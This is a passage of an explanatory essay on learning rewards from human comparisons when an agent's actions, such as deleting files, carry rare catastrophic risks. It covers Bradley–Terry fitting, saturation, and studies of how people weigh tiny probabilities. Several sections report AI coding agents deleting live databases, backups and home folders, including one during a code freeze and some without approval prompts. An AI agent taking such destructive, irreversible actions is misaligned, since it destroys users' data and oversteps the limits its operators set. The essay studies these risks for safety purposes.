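# Human feedback on actions with rare catastrophic outcomes

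## Learning a reward from human comparisons when an action might cause disaster

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when a good result is easier to recognise than to define. For example, nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick one. The person who picks is the evaluator, and each pick is a comparison. Developers use many thousands of comparisons to build a reward model, a program that assigns a number to any response, and then train the system to produce responses with higher numbers.

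An agent, meaning an AI system that runs commands, edits files or sends messages on a user's behalf, is harder to evaluate than a chatbot. The evaluator can read a chatbot's finished text, but judging a command depends on knowing what happens once it runs. Some commands, such as deleting files, almost always end well but carry a tiny chance of severe harm. The reward for such a command should depend on how small that chance is, but RLHF gets this information from people, who judge small probabilities poorly.

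### From choices to numbers

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, set out the standard procedure in a form that makes its inputs easy to see. Each record in the dataset holds a request, two responses to it, and a mark for which response won. There is no entry for how much better the winner was. The developers then need a rule that connects marks to numbers, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

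P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The left side is the chance that an evaluator prefers A to B, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. It rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and to more than 99% for a difference of 5. The chance depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

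Developers fit the reward model by searching for the rewards that make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible. The model is normally a neural network that takes in the request and the response, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. The developers then adjust the AI system to raise its average reward over many requests, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but use the same formula.

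Averaging can give disasters their proper weight. If a ruined database scores −100,000 and a slightly slow job scores −1, then one ruined database outweighs tens of thousands of slow jobs in the average, as it should. But no evaluator ever states the −100,000. The procedure has to infer the size of a reward gap from how often people choose one option over the other, which works tolerably when they disagree but fails once nearly all of them choose the same way. Even that frequency usually can't be observed directly because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, real datasets typically contain a single comparison for any given pair of responses. The fit therefore has to rely on similar cases.

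### Actions as lotteries

In decision theory, a lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. In a footnote, Whitfill and Slocum treat choosing a finished text as the trivial case, a lottery that yields that text with probability 1. A file deletion has to be described by several outcomes and their probabilities, because the same command can free some disk space or wipe out the only copy of something.

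The standard way to value a lottery is by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum in the Bradley–Terry formula to model preferences between the actions of a robot steering among pedestrians. Each action, such as slowing down or turning left, has a range of possible outcomes because the people nearby may move in different ways, and collisions are rare but serious. The chance that an evaluator prefers one action to another then depends on the difference in their expected utilities, multiplied by a factor for how consistent the evaluator's choices are.

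That factor means the learned reward has no natural unit. A careless group of evaluators and a careful group with exactly the same values would produce rewards of different sizes, because the careless group's choices would be closer to 50%.

Tung and colleagues used simulated users, so their experiment gives no evidence that people choose according to the formula, which remains an assumption. They also note that in the usual set-up the evaluator often sees one fixed course of events, although the action could lead to several in the real world. An evaluator who doesn't know the possible outcomes and their probabilities can't choose by expected utility.

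### Deleting with or without a backup

Suppose an agent has to tidy a server. It can delete the old files (option A) or back them up before deleting them (option B). Option A saves ten minutes, which counts as 1 unit, but with probability p it destroys data that somebody needed, a loss of 100,000 units. At ten minutes a unit, that loss equals a million minutes, or roughly eight years of one person's working time, which is high but not unreasonable for a company's records. All the figures are hypothetical.

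The expected utility of A relative to B is 1 − 100,000 × p. The two options are equally good at the break-even probability, which is the gain divided by the loss, or 1 in 100,000. If p is 1 in 1,000, A is worth 1 − 100 = −99 units, so skipping the backup is much worse than making one. If p is 1 in 1,000,000, A is worth 1 − 0.1 = +0.9 units, so making the backup wastes nine minutes.

The evaluator may see exactly the same thing in both cases. The command can be identical, and even at the higher risk the deletion ends well 999 times out of 1,000. An ideal evaluator would know p, calculate expected value correctly, and follow the Bradley–Terry formula with one unit of value equal to one unit of reward. This evaluator would choose A about 71% of the time at one in a million, half the time at break-even, and essentially never at one in a thousand. Comparisons can therefore carry information about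 p in principle, but whether they do depends on how far real evaluators fall short of this ideal.

The example treats B as free of risk, but backups can be lost too. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent doing a routine task erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and then erased the backups. The account comes from the founder, who said two days later that the data was back. Where a backup can fail, p should be the extra chance of loss from skipping it.

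### Small chances over many actions

Someone deleting files once can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, but an agent's developer can't, because every copy of the agent repeats the same trained habit on every server it tidies. If each of n actions has the same independent chance p of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, this is about 63%.

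| Chance of loss per deletion | Value of A compared with B, per deletion | Expected losses in a million deletions | Chance of at least one loss | Total value of A over a million deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −99 | 1,000 | effectively 100% | −99,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 99.995% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | +0.9 | 1 | 63% | +900,000 |

In the bottom row, the million deletions save a million units and lose 100,000 on average, so the 63% chance of wrecking somebody's data isn't enough by itself to justify backups. Anyone who still wants them must either value the loss at more than 100,000 units or reject expected utility as the standard, perhaps because the person whose records vanish gets nothing from the minutes other people save. Both positions are respectable.

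A million actions is also a modest number by now. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents running on the company's models. About 0.8% of them, or some 8,000, appeared irreversible. This figure is rough, because the category is much wider than data loss (the example given is an email to a customer) and Anthropic's own model, Claude, labeled the calls. If the figure is right, every 125 million tool calls include about a million irreversible ones.

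### Mishaps on record

The closest real counterpart to the server example is from July 2026, when OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who explained that the model was most often trying to set up a temporary directory by changing HOME, the setting for the location of the user's personal folder, and deleted the personal folder by mistake. Most of the affected users had given the agent full access without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits which files a program can touch). Deleting a temporary directory is routine, so an evaluator comparing two transcripts would have had little reason to examine that step.

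OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) had already warned that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. It also describes a remedy. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model was rewarded for leaving those edits in place. A computer can check whether an edit survived, so the developer doesn't need human comparisons for this kind of harm. The remedy depends on the harm being common enough, or easy enough to stage, to appear during training.

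In an earlier case, Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025, based on posts by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted a live company database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes replays of that situation and nine other destructive incidents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in the researchers' own agent software, one of three Replit replays ended in harm, while none of three did with the same model in Claude Code, the commercial product. The uncertainty in these replays was partly about which commands the agent would issue, whereas in the server example it is about what a given command happens to destroy. For a person deciding whether to let the agent act, both are part of the same risk.

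In the rest of those replays, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, both running unattended, each went through nine of the ten situations without harm in 27 sessions, which is far too few to reveal a risk of one in a thousand. In the tenth, a placeholder deletion, both lost files every time. Neither model caught a hazard that passed the user's own check, such as a placeholder with the right checksum. Risk that clusters like this casts doubt on the assumption of independence behind the 63%. If a million deletions share one hidden fault, the likely result is either no losses or a great many together. The expected number of losses stays the same, but the chance of at least one falls, and the losses are much larger when they do occur.

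None of this gives a value for p. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and classed 158 of them as incidents with confirmed harm. Among cases where they could tell whether the victim could recover the files, 40% involved full or partial permanent loss. The reports are useful evidence of severity but not of frequency, because people post about wiped drives and rarely about clean-ups that went fine.

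Some of the clean-ups that went fine are alarming. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) recounts an anonymised case in which two agents, working without approval prompts, issued commands that deleted tables on live production systems. Both tables turned out to be temporary ones that the developer had meant to rebuild. No data was lost, and the organisation recorded no security incident. But no control in place could have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran. This is a case of option A turning out well, and it is not counted as a disaster or a near miss.

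### Three ways to misjudge a small chance

An evaluator who compares A with B therefore has to estimate p with little help, and three human tendencies make this harder. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while largely ignoring how likely it is, so an evaluator imagining a wiped database insists on the backup even if the risk is one in a million. Insensitivity to small probabilities means treating very different small chances as nearly the same, so one in a thousand and one in a million both seem "very unlikely". Compression means squeezing judgments together near the end of a scale, so two deletions whose risks differ a thousandfold might score 9 and 9.5 out of 10 for safety.

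These errors can push the choice in either direction, but the losses are unequal. An evaluator who always favours the backup loses 0.9 units per deletion when the risk is one in a million. An evaluator who always favours speed loses 99 units per deletion when the risk is one in a thousand, or 110 times as much. Training an agent to be cautious regardless of the probabilities would still waste time, because it faces such choices often, and a thousand needless backups that each lose a net nine minutes add up to 150 hours.

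## How much a comparison can reveal about a rare harm

Suppose evaluators know p exactly and weigh it correctly. Their choices might still not show how bad losing a database is, because each comparison records only which option the evaluator preferred. A developer can ask them to compare outcomes, such as a wiped database and a tidy server, or lotteries, such as a deletion with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping the database and a deletion with no such chance.

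### Comparing the disaster with a normal result

When nearly everyone chooses the same outcome in a comparison, their choices no longer show how much better that outcome is. This is called saturation, and it happens when the alternative is a wiped database. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the wiped database is worse by 100,000 units, the probability that a person picks it is exp(−100,000), a decimal with more than 43,000 zeros after the point. A gap of 23 units would look much the same in practice, since it would produce only about one vote for the wiped database if everyone on Earth made the comparison once.

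Trivial and vital improvements can look alike because a comparison records which answer won, not how much better it was. Whitfill and Slocum imagine fixing an obvious spelling error in one answer and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice in another. Each correction would win almost every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal importance. They also prove that, because of this missing information, no training method can always find the best model from wins and losses alone.

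When the choices are unanimous, the standard fit has no finite solution, because widening the gap between the scores always makes those choices slightly more probable. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that the best score for an undefeated item is infinite. A finite solution exists only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. A disaster that never wins a comparison violates this condition.

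Developers can get a finite number by adding a penalty on large rewards. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) does so with a penalty proportional to the squares of the scores. Suppose that 10,000 evaluators all prefer the tidy server to the wiped database, and that the penalty is r²/2, where r is the fitted gap between the two. The fit then maximises

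10,000 × log(1/(1 + exp(−r))) − r²/2

The first part is the log-probability of the 10,000 choices, which climbs towards zero as r grows. The penalty grows faster and faster. The best value of r is the point where a small increase costs as much in penalty as it gains in fit:

10,000/(1 + exp(r)) = r

The solution is about 7.2, so the reward model prices the lost database at 7.2 units instead of 100,000.

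The fitted value of the ten minutes saved by skipping the backup is almost exactly right. People split 73% to 27% when the gap is 1 unit, and with 10,000 such choices the same penalty lowers the fitted gap only to 0.9995. Under the fitted reward, the expected value of skipping the backup is then about 1 − 7.2 × p, where p is the probability that the deletion destroys the data. This stays positive until p reaches 14%, while the true break-even point is 1 in 100,000. An agent trained on this reward would skip the backup on a server where one deletion in eight destroys the data, with a true expected loss of about 12,500 units each time.

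Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when several reward functions fit the same data, the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in use. Here the results differ. A loss of 7.2 and a loss of 100,000 both rank the wiped database last, but they lead to opposite actions for every p between 1 in 100,000 and 14%.

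More data barely helps. A million unanimous comparisons raise r to 11.4, and a billion raise it only to 17.8. Making the penalty a hundred times weaker has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as many comparisons. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, performance levelled off once the penalty was weak enough, so its exact strength hardly mattered. In the database example, however, the strength of the penalty largely determines r.

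Such penalties go back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought comparisons into modern reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their penalty by checking how well the reward model predicted comparisons held back from training, then rescaled the rewards to a constant spread. Neither step uses any information about how bad an outcome is. They also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, because people slip at a steady rate even when the difference is extreme. Those random answers would give the wiped database 5% of the votes, and without the allowance, the formula would turn 95% against 5% into a gap of 2.9 units, however bad the outcome was. With the allowance, 95% is the highest share the model can predict, so any large gap fits the votes.

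Fitted reward gaps on real data are also small. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and found typical gaps of 8.8 to 11.3 units. The typical gap was 10.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 11.3 for a general one. All four models were tested on the same general-purpose questions, so the figures don't show how they would score a disaster. But nothing in the method would make one gap ten thousand times the usual size.

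A lopsided comparison carries little information. By Bong and Rinaldo's formula, a comparison between options 10 units apart carries about 1/5,500 as much information as one between equals. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that a small error in the estimated choice frequency can produce a reward error larger by a factor exponential in the range of rewards. Their algorithm avoids this exponential scaling by comparing new responses with steadily better ones, which keeps the comparisons close. It works well for finding the best response, but a developer who wants to estimate how bad a disaster would be needs the size of the large reward gap itself.

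Because reward gaps add up, a developer could in principle span the 100,000 units to the disaster with a chain of gradually worsening harms. At 2 units a step, where 88% of evaluators choose the milder harm, the chain needs 50,000 steps. Longer steps bring back saturation, where nearly all evaluators choose the milder harm and small errors in the measured percentage can greatly change the result. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three options. If 99% of people prefer the first to the second and 2% prefer the second to the third, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that 67% prefer the first to the third. That implied figure rises to 99.5% if the 99% becomes 99.99%, and falls to 50% if it becomes 98.01%.

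### Comparing one risk with another

Lotteries get round saturation because a small probability shrinks the loss to a size that people can disagree about. Take two deletion commands that save the same time, one perfectly safe and the other with chance p of destroying the database. The safe command is better by d = 100,000 × p units. For small d, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a share of about 1/2 + d/4 will choose it. With n comparisons, chance alone typically moves the observed share by 1/(2√n), its standard error. To detect the difference at two standard errors, the developer needs

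d/4 = 2 × 1/(2√n), which gives n = 16/d²

Even this estimate is optimistic, because a sample of that size misses the difference half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many comparisons. If evaluators were ten times as erratic as the formula assumes, the required number would be a hundred times as large.

| Chance of data loss | Cost of the risk per deletion | Comparisons needed | Expected losses in a billion deletions |
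|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 units | a handful, all unanimous | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 unit | 16 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 units | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01 units | 160,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.001 units | 16 million | 10 |

If each deletion has a one in ten million chance of destroying a database, the expected loss is 0.01 units per deletion, equivalent to six seconds of someone's time. No single user would notice a loss that small, but a billion such deletions would destroy about 100 databases, while an equally quick command would have destroyed none.

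Collecting 160,000 comparisons is possible. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of short video clips, and at that pace the job would take 130 to 220 hours. But judging a command on a server takes longer, and all 160,000 comparisons would settle only one pair of commands. A reward model can pool comparisons of similar commands, but only to the extent that their risks are similar. Choosing better pairs also has limits. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, a better arrangement of comparisons improved accuracy when the differences in reward were large, but couldn't produce a good fit when they were very small.

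Rarity alone does not make a harm hard to detect, because d is the probability multiplied by the loss. A 1% chance of losing 10 units and a one-in-ten-million chance of losing a million units both have an expected loss of 0.1 units, and both take 1,600 comparisons to detect. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing ten billion units has an expected loss of 1,000 units, and ideal evaluators would reject it unanimously. The risks with the largest expected losses are therefore the easiest to detect, provided evaluators perceive them correctly.

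Under the same condition, lotteries can even show how large the loss is relative to the gain, which direct comparison of outcomes could not. Suppose a developer tells evaluators the value of p and varies it until they split evenly between deleting at once and making a backup. If that happens at 1 in 100,000, the loss must be 100,000 times the gain. Estimating this ratio to within 10% would take about 1,600 comparisons near that point, plus some more to find the right region. That number is manageable, but the method also requires evaluators who respond differently to 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and they are much harder to find.

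If evaluators know the probability p of the harm but the developer doesn't, their choices reveal only p times the size of the loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 100,000 units are equally bad on average, so the developer can't tell them apart from any number of comparisons between them. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a general ambiguity, in which raising the reward of one possible outcome and lowering that of another can leave an action's average reward unchanged. The ambiguity is harmless while the probabilities stay the same, since the best action is the same either way. It matters once the agent moves to a server where deletions fail more often, because the developer then needs to know the loss itself to calculate the new average.

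### Does every harm have a price?

All these calculations assume that the harm is only finitely bad. This is controversial when the harm is a death, though hardly so when it is the loss of a database. Expected utility theory includes the assumption as its continuity axiom, which says that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there must be some probability above zero at which they would rather take that chance of Z, and otherwise get X, than get Y for certain.

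The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known illustration, retold in *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011). Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. If their preferences are continuous, as the argument assumes, they would accept some small enough chance of death for the extra three cents. With a life valued at $5.5 million, that chance is about 1 in 183 million. Arrow admitted that this conclusion could seem "outrageous at first blush".

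The case for the axiom is that people and governments make such trades all the time. A driver who crosses town to save a few dollars accepts a small chance of dying. Regulators do the same openly. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes the usual method of multiplying the expected number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life", then about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth about $8, though this doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for $8 million.

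A catastrophe can also be finitely bad without its badness being proportional to the number of victims. Rheinberger and Treich discuss legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of three hazards: 200 deaths for certain, an even chance of 400, and a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million. Each causes 200 deaths on average, so standard cost-benefit analysis treats them alike, while Sunstein would tackle the last one first. Continuity allows this priority, because the loss of 200 million people can be more than a million times as bad as the loss of 200.

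Chanel and Chichilnisky offer an experiment as evidence against the axiom. In 1998, members of a French research centre in quantitative economics were asked by e-mail to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal, and to say whether they would swallow one at random for €152,450. Of the 64 who replied, 33 refused. Under expected utility, each refusal implies that the person valued their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output at the time. In 2009, 77 of 120 refused.

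The result is weak evidence that life has no price. The offer was hypothetical, and some participants said they might have taken the pill for a larger sum. One person switched from no to yes after reflecting that daily life involved much bigger risks for much smaller rewards. Chanel and Chichilnisky find it plausible that those who refused thought about the poison and not about what one in a billion means, although most of them had studied or taught statistics at graduate level. If so, the refusals reflect an error about probability more than a considered view about death.

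Chichilnisky's alternative (*An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, 2000) drops the continuity axiom and requires choices to be sensitive to rare events. The resulting rule adds a term to expected utility that depends only on extreme events. When there are finitely many options, Chanel and Chichilnisky compare it to a mixture of expected utility and maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) show that Chichilnisky's rule amounts to maximising expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome.

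On the server, this mixture would penalise deletion without a backup by the same amount whether the chance of losing the database was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. That has some appeal when the alternative is perfectly safe, but backups can fail too. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so the extra term cancels and the choice depends only on expected utility. A stricter rule that minimised the chance of disaster before considering anything else would avoid the tie, but an agent following it would take unlimited time to reduce a risk from two in a trillion to one in a trillion.

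Keeping the axiom has awkward results of its own when losses can grow without limit. Buchholz and Schymura (2010), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, argue that with plausible levels of risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate a decision even if its probability is negligible. For example, suppose a person's utility is −1/c, where c is their consumption and is normally 1. A catastrophe that leaves a billionth of normal consumption has a utility of minus one billion. This person would give up 99.9% of their consumption to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of it. If their utility were instead the square root of c, which can't fall below zero, they would give up only about two millionths.

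Buchholz and Schymura reject both results. They think society should limit what it pays to avoid a catastrophic risk, but that the risk's influence shouldn't vanish as its probability approaches zero. They add that most alternatives to expected utility give catastrophes even more weight and so could make the tyranny worse. This is also a fair objection to Chichilnisky's rule.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the problem is the choice of utility function. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) derives the conditions a utility function must meet for expected utility to stay finite even when extreme losses are unusually likely. For a reward model, the simplest way to keep it finite is to cap the worst loss at some very large number. But someone has to choose the cap, and the agent's behaviour towards the rarest risks will depend on that choice.

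Refusals alone cannot show that an evaluator would reject any chance of a harm, however small, to save ten minutes. An evaluator who gives the harm a large enough finite weight would also refuse at every probability tested. Refusing a gain of 1 unit at a one-in-a-million chance of the harm shows only that the evaluator gives it a weight of more than a million units. To rule out a weight of a trillion units, the developer would have to test a chance of one in a trillion. Refusals can therefore only raise the lower limit on the weight, while regular acceptance at a known probability would show that the weight is finite.

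A reward model trained on such refusals would still assign the harm a finite loss. With the same penalty as before, 10,000 unanimous refusals at one in a million produce a gap of 7.2 units between the two actions and an implied loss of 8.2 million. The same refusals at one in a billion imply a loss of 8.2 billion. An implied loss that keeps rising as the tested probability falls would be good evidence that no finite loss represents the evaluators' view of the harm, but only if the developer could be sure that they had considered the probabilities, because evaluators who ignored them would produce the same pattern.

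## How people read very small probabilities

Comparisons between risks can show how bad evaluators think a data loss is, but only if the evaluators can tell very small probabilities apart. Experiments on gambling and insurance suggest that people who hear a very small probability, such as one in a million, tend to round it to zero, give it the weight of a much larger one, or notice only that a risk exists and ignore its size.

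There is less evidence on very small probabilities than the size of the literature suggests. Perfors and Van Dam (2018) point out in *Human decision making in black swan situations* that laboratory studies of "rare" events mostly use chances of 5% or more, and the smallest they could find was around 1 in 200. In the server example, skipping the backup at a risk of 1 in 200 would lose an average of 499 units each time. The risks that are hard to judge in an agent's work are far smaller than those in most experiments.

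### A small chance of losing everything

Perfors and Van Dam therefore designed a game with much smaller risks. In their first experiment, 519 Americans recruited online each started with between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and chose between a safer and a riskier option. One group saw a one-risk version, in which the safer option gave a 50% chance of winning 5 points and no chance of losing any. The riskier option paid more but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing every point. The other group saw a two-risk version, in which the safer option also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, and the riskier option made that loss fifteen times as likely.

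In both versions, the riskier option was better on average for anyone with fewer than 5,000 points and worse for anyone with more, so a participant who calculated expected values would have chosen the same way in either. But judging by the reported test statistics, about 56% of the one-risk group took the riskless option, while about 69% of the two-risk group took the riskier one.

People who rounded 1 in 1,000 down to zero would have taken the riskier option in both versions, because it paid more. Perfors and Van Dam suggest instead that people notice whether an option carries a risk but not how large the risk is. When only one option can wipe them out, they count that against it. When both can, the two risks seem to cancel, so people choose the option with the larger gain. Perfors and Van Dam connect this to earlier research suggesting that people often store numbers as a rough gist, such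 as "tiny chance", rather than as exact quantities.

The second experiment, with 485 new participants, raised the risks about tenfold and changed the payoffs so that the safer option was much better on average at every starting level. Most people still chose as those in the first experiment had. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 60% took the riskless option in the one-risk version and 57% took the riskier option in the two-risk version. This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the first experiment gave, because there the riskier option was better for people with few points.

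Before learning the outcome of their single choice, participants also picked a policy for 2,000 plays of the same game. They could stay with one option throughout or switch when their points passed a level they chose. The chance of ruin at least once in 2,000 plays is 18% if the risk per play is 1 in 10,000, 86% if it is 10 in 10,000, and 95% if it is 15 in 10,000. In simulations of the first experiment, the safer option finished about 3,000 points ahead.

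Fewer than a fifth of participants chose to switch between options. Among the rest, the one-risk group in the first experiment favoured the riskless option much more strongly than it had for a single play, but the two-risk group still leaned slightly towards the riskier one. In the second experiment, the two-risk group showed no preference, although the safer option was worth about 2,600 points more over the 2,000 plays. Perfors and Van Dam read this as a sign that people had registered the difference in risk to some degree. The policy question is also closer to an evaluator's task, since a trained agent will repeat whatever behaviour the evaluator rewards.

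Changing how much people stood to lose had no detectable effect on their choices. In both experiments, those with 7,000 points chose much like those with 3,000, for the single play and for the policy, although in the first experiment their choices should have flipped at 5,000.

The stakes were small, however. Even 7,000 points were worth only 70 cents, on top of a guaranteed $1.25. Perfors and Van Dam acknowledge this, along with the fact that real catastrophes would be unethical and that the gap between 3,000 and 7,000 points may have been too small to affect anyone. They also suspect that the words "lose everything" drew attention away from the numbers. For a single play in the first experiment, the two options differed in expected value by at most about three points, or three hundredths of a cent, so participants had almost no financial reason to work out which was better. The policy question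 is better evidence, because 3,000 points were worth 30 cents, nearly a quarter of the guaranteed pay.

### Paying nothing or far too much

A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. Insurance experiments also measure the strength of the preference, because people state how much they would pay to avoid a loss. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids stayed close to the expected loss until the probability fell to 1%. At 1%, where the expected loss is 4 cents, the bids split into two clusters, one at zero and the other far above 4 cents.

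When McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40, the bids split in a similar way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds of play. This suggests that people didn't bid zero just because four cents was too little to care about. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found the same pattern with large sums and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, as they almost always are for an evaluator looking at a deletion command, fewer people refused to pay, the rest offered more, and worry affected the amounts much more than judged probability did.

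The zero bids fit the idea that people treat a hazard as impossible when its probability is below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. It discusses both this threshold explanation and one other, that each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, which makes large losses seem less bad than their size suggests.

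Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, apply the idea of a "threshold level of concern" to floods. They cite an official estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. That figure alone is weak evidence for a threshold, because people go without insurance for many reasons, including its price.

Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2008), in *Insurance Purchase for Low-Probability Losses*, tested the idea more directly. They varied the probability of a loss while keeping the expected loss and the insurer's markup constant, and participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses. The paper concludes that something other than low probability must explain why people underinsure against disasters. The result is evidence against a shared threshold within the range of probabilities tested, but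 it does not rule out a lower threshold or one that only some people have. The split bids suggest that people differ a great deal.

The apparent threshold could also be a reasonable response to the effort of finding out a probability. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) propose that people would weigh a rare loss correctly if they knew its probability, but that learning it seems more trouble than it is worth. People do seem to make little effort. In an experiment on risky managerial decisions, described in the review *High Stakes Decision Making* by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001), only 22% of participants asked for probabilities. Even in a group that received exact probabilities, fewer than 20% used the word "probability" when talking through their decision.

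Effort is only part of the problem, so a developer can't solve it just by showing the evaluator a reliable figure for p. Many of the people who refused to pay anything in the experiment by Schade and colleagues had been told the exact probability. At least for them, the problem was how they used the number.

### Prelec's weighting function

Economists describe inflated probabilities precisely with prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose between risky options. In this theory, a person multiplies the value of an outcome by a decision weight, w(p), instead of by its probability, p. Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, gives the standard reason for using decision weights. Many people prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, and many would also pay $5 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000. The average gain or loss from each gamble is $5,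 so the same person seems to seek risk in one case and avoid it in the other. Both choices make sense if the decision weight for a 1-in-1,000 chance is greater than 0.001.

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived one of the most widely used formulas for these weights:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a person tells probabilities apart. −ln p measures how unlikely the event is, and equals 6.9 for 1 in 1,000 and 13.8 for 1 in 1,000,000. Raising it to the power γ shrinks large values proportionally more than small ones, and the outer exponential turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. When γ is below 1, the formula raises probabilities under about 37% and lowers those above.

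For a probability of 1 in 1,000, with γ = 0.61, 6.9 becomes 3.25, and the weight is exp(−3.25), or 0.039. For one in a million, 13.8 becomes 4.96, and the weight is 0.007. The first probability is a thousand times the second, but its weight is only about 5.5 times as large, so the formula is insensitive to the difference between them. It also inflates both probabilities, by a factor of 39 for 1 in 1,000 and 7,000 for one in a million.

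The value 0.61 is typical. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average of 0.68 across several formulas. Estimates from Prelec's formula were about 0.08 lower than those from a common alternative. The estimates vary widely, and differences in how researchers ran the studies explain only about a fifth of the variation.

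Prelec built the formula to capture the feeling that two chances in a million are no different from one. At γ = 0.61, doubling the chance from one in a million to two raises its weight by only 17%. He gives the example of someone who prefers a certain $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, but also prefers a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. Most people can see the appeal of this combination, but expected utility rules it out because the larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one in both choices.

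That appeal raises the question of whether a developer should correct for these weights. Barberis stresses that a weight is different from a belief, since a person can know that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and still give it more weight than expected utility theory would. He writes that overestimating a chance is a mistake, but that it is less clear whether overweighting one is. If evaluators want rare disasters to count for more, a developer who removes the extra weight overrules their preference.

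Some recent experiments suggest that much of the extra weight comes from confusion. Imai and colleagues cite one by Oprea (2024) that removed the risk from the choices but kept them equally complicated. People showed the same kind of insensitivity. In another, by Oprea and Vieider (2024), the insensitivity disappeared when people saw sample draws from options whose probabilities they already knew. The draws gave them no new information, so they should not have changed a settled preference about risk.

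### Why the curve is unreliable near zero

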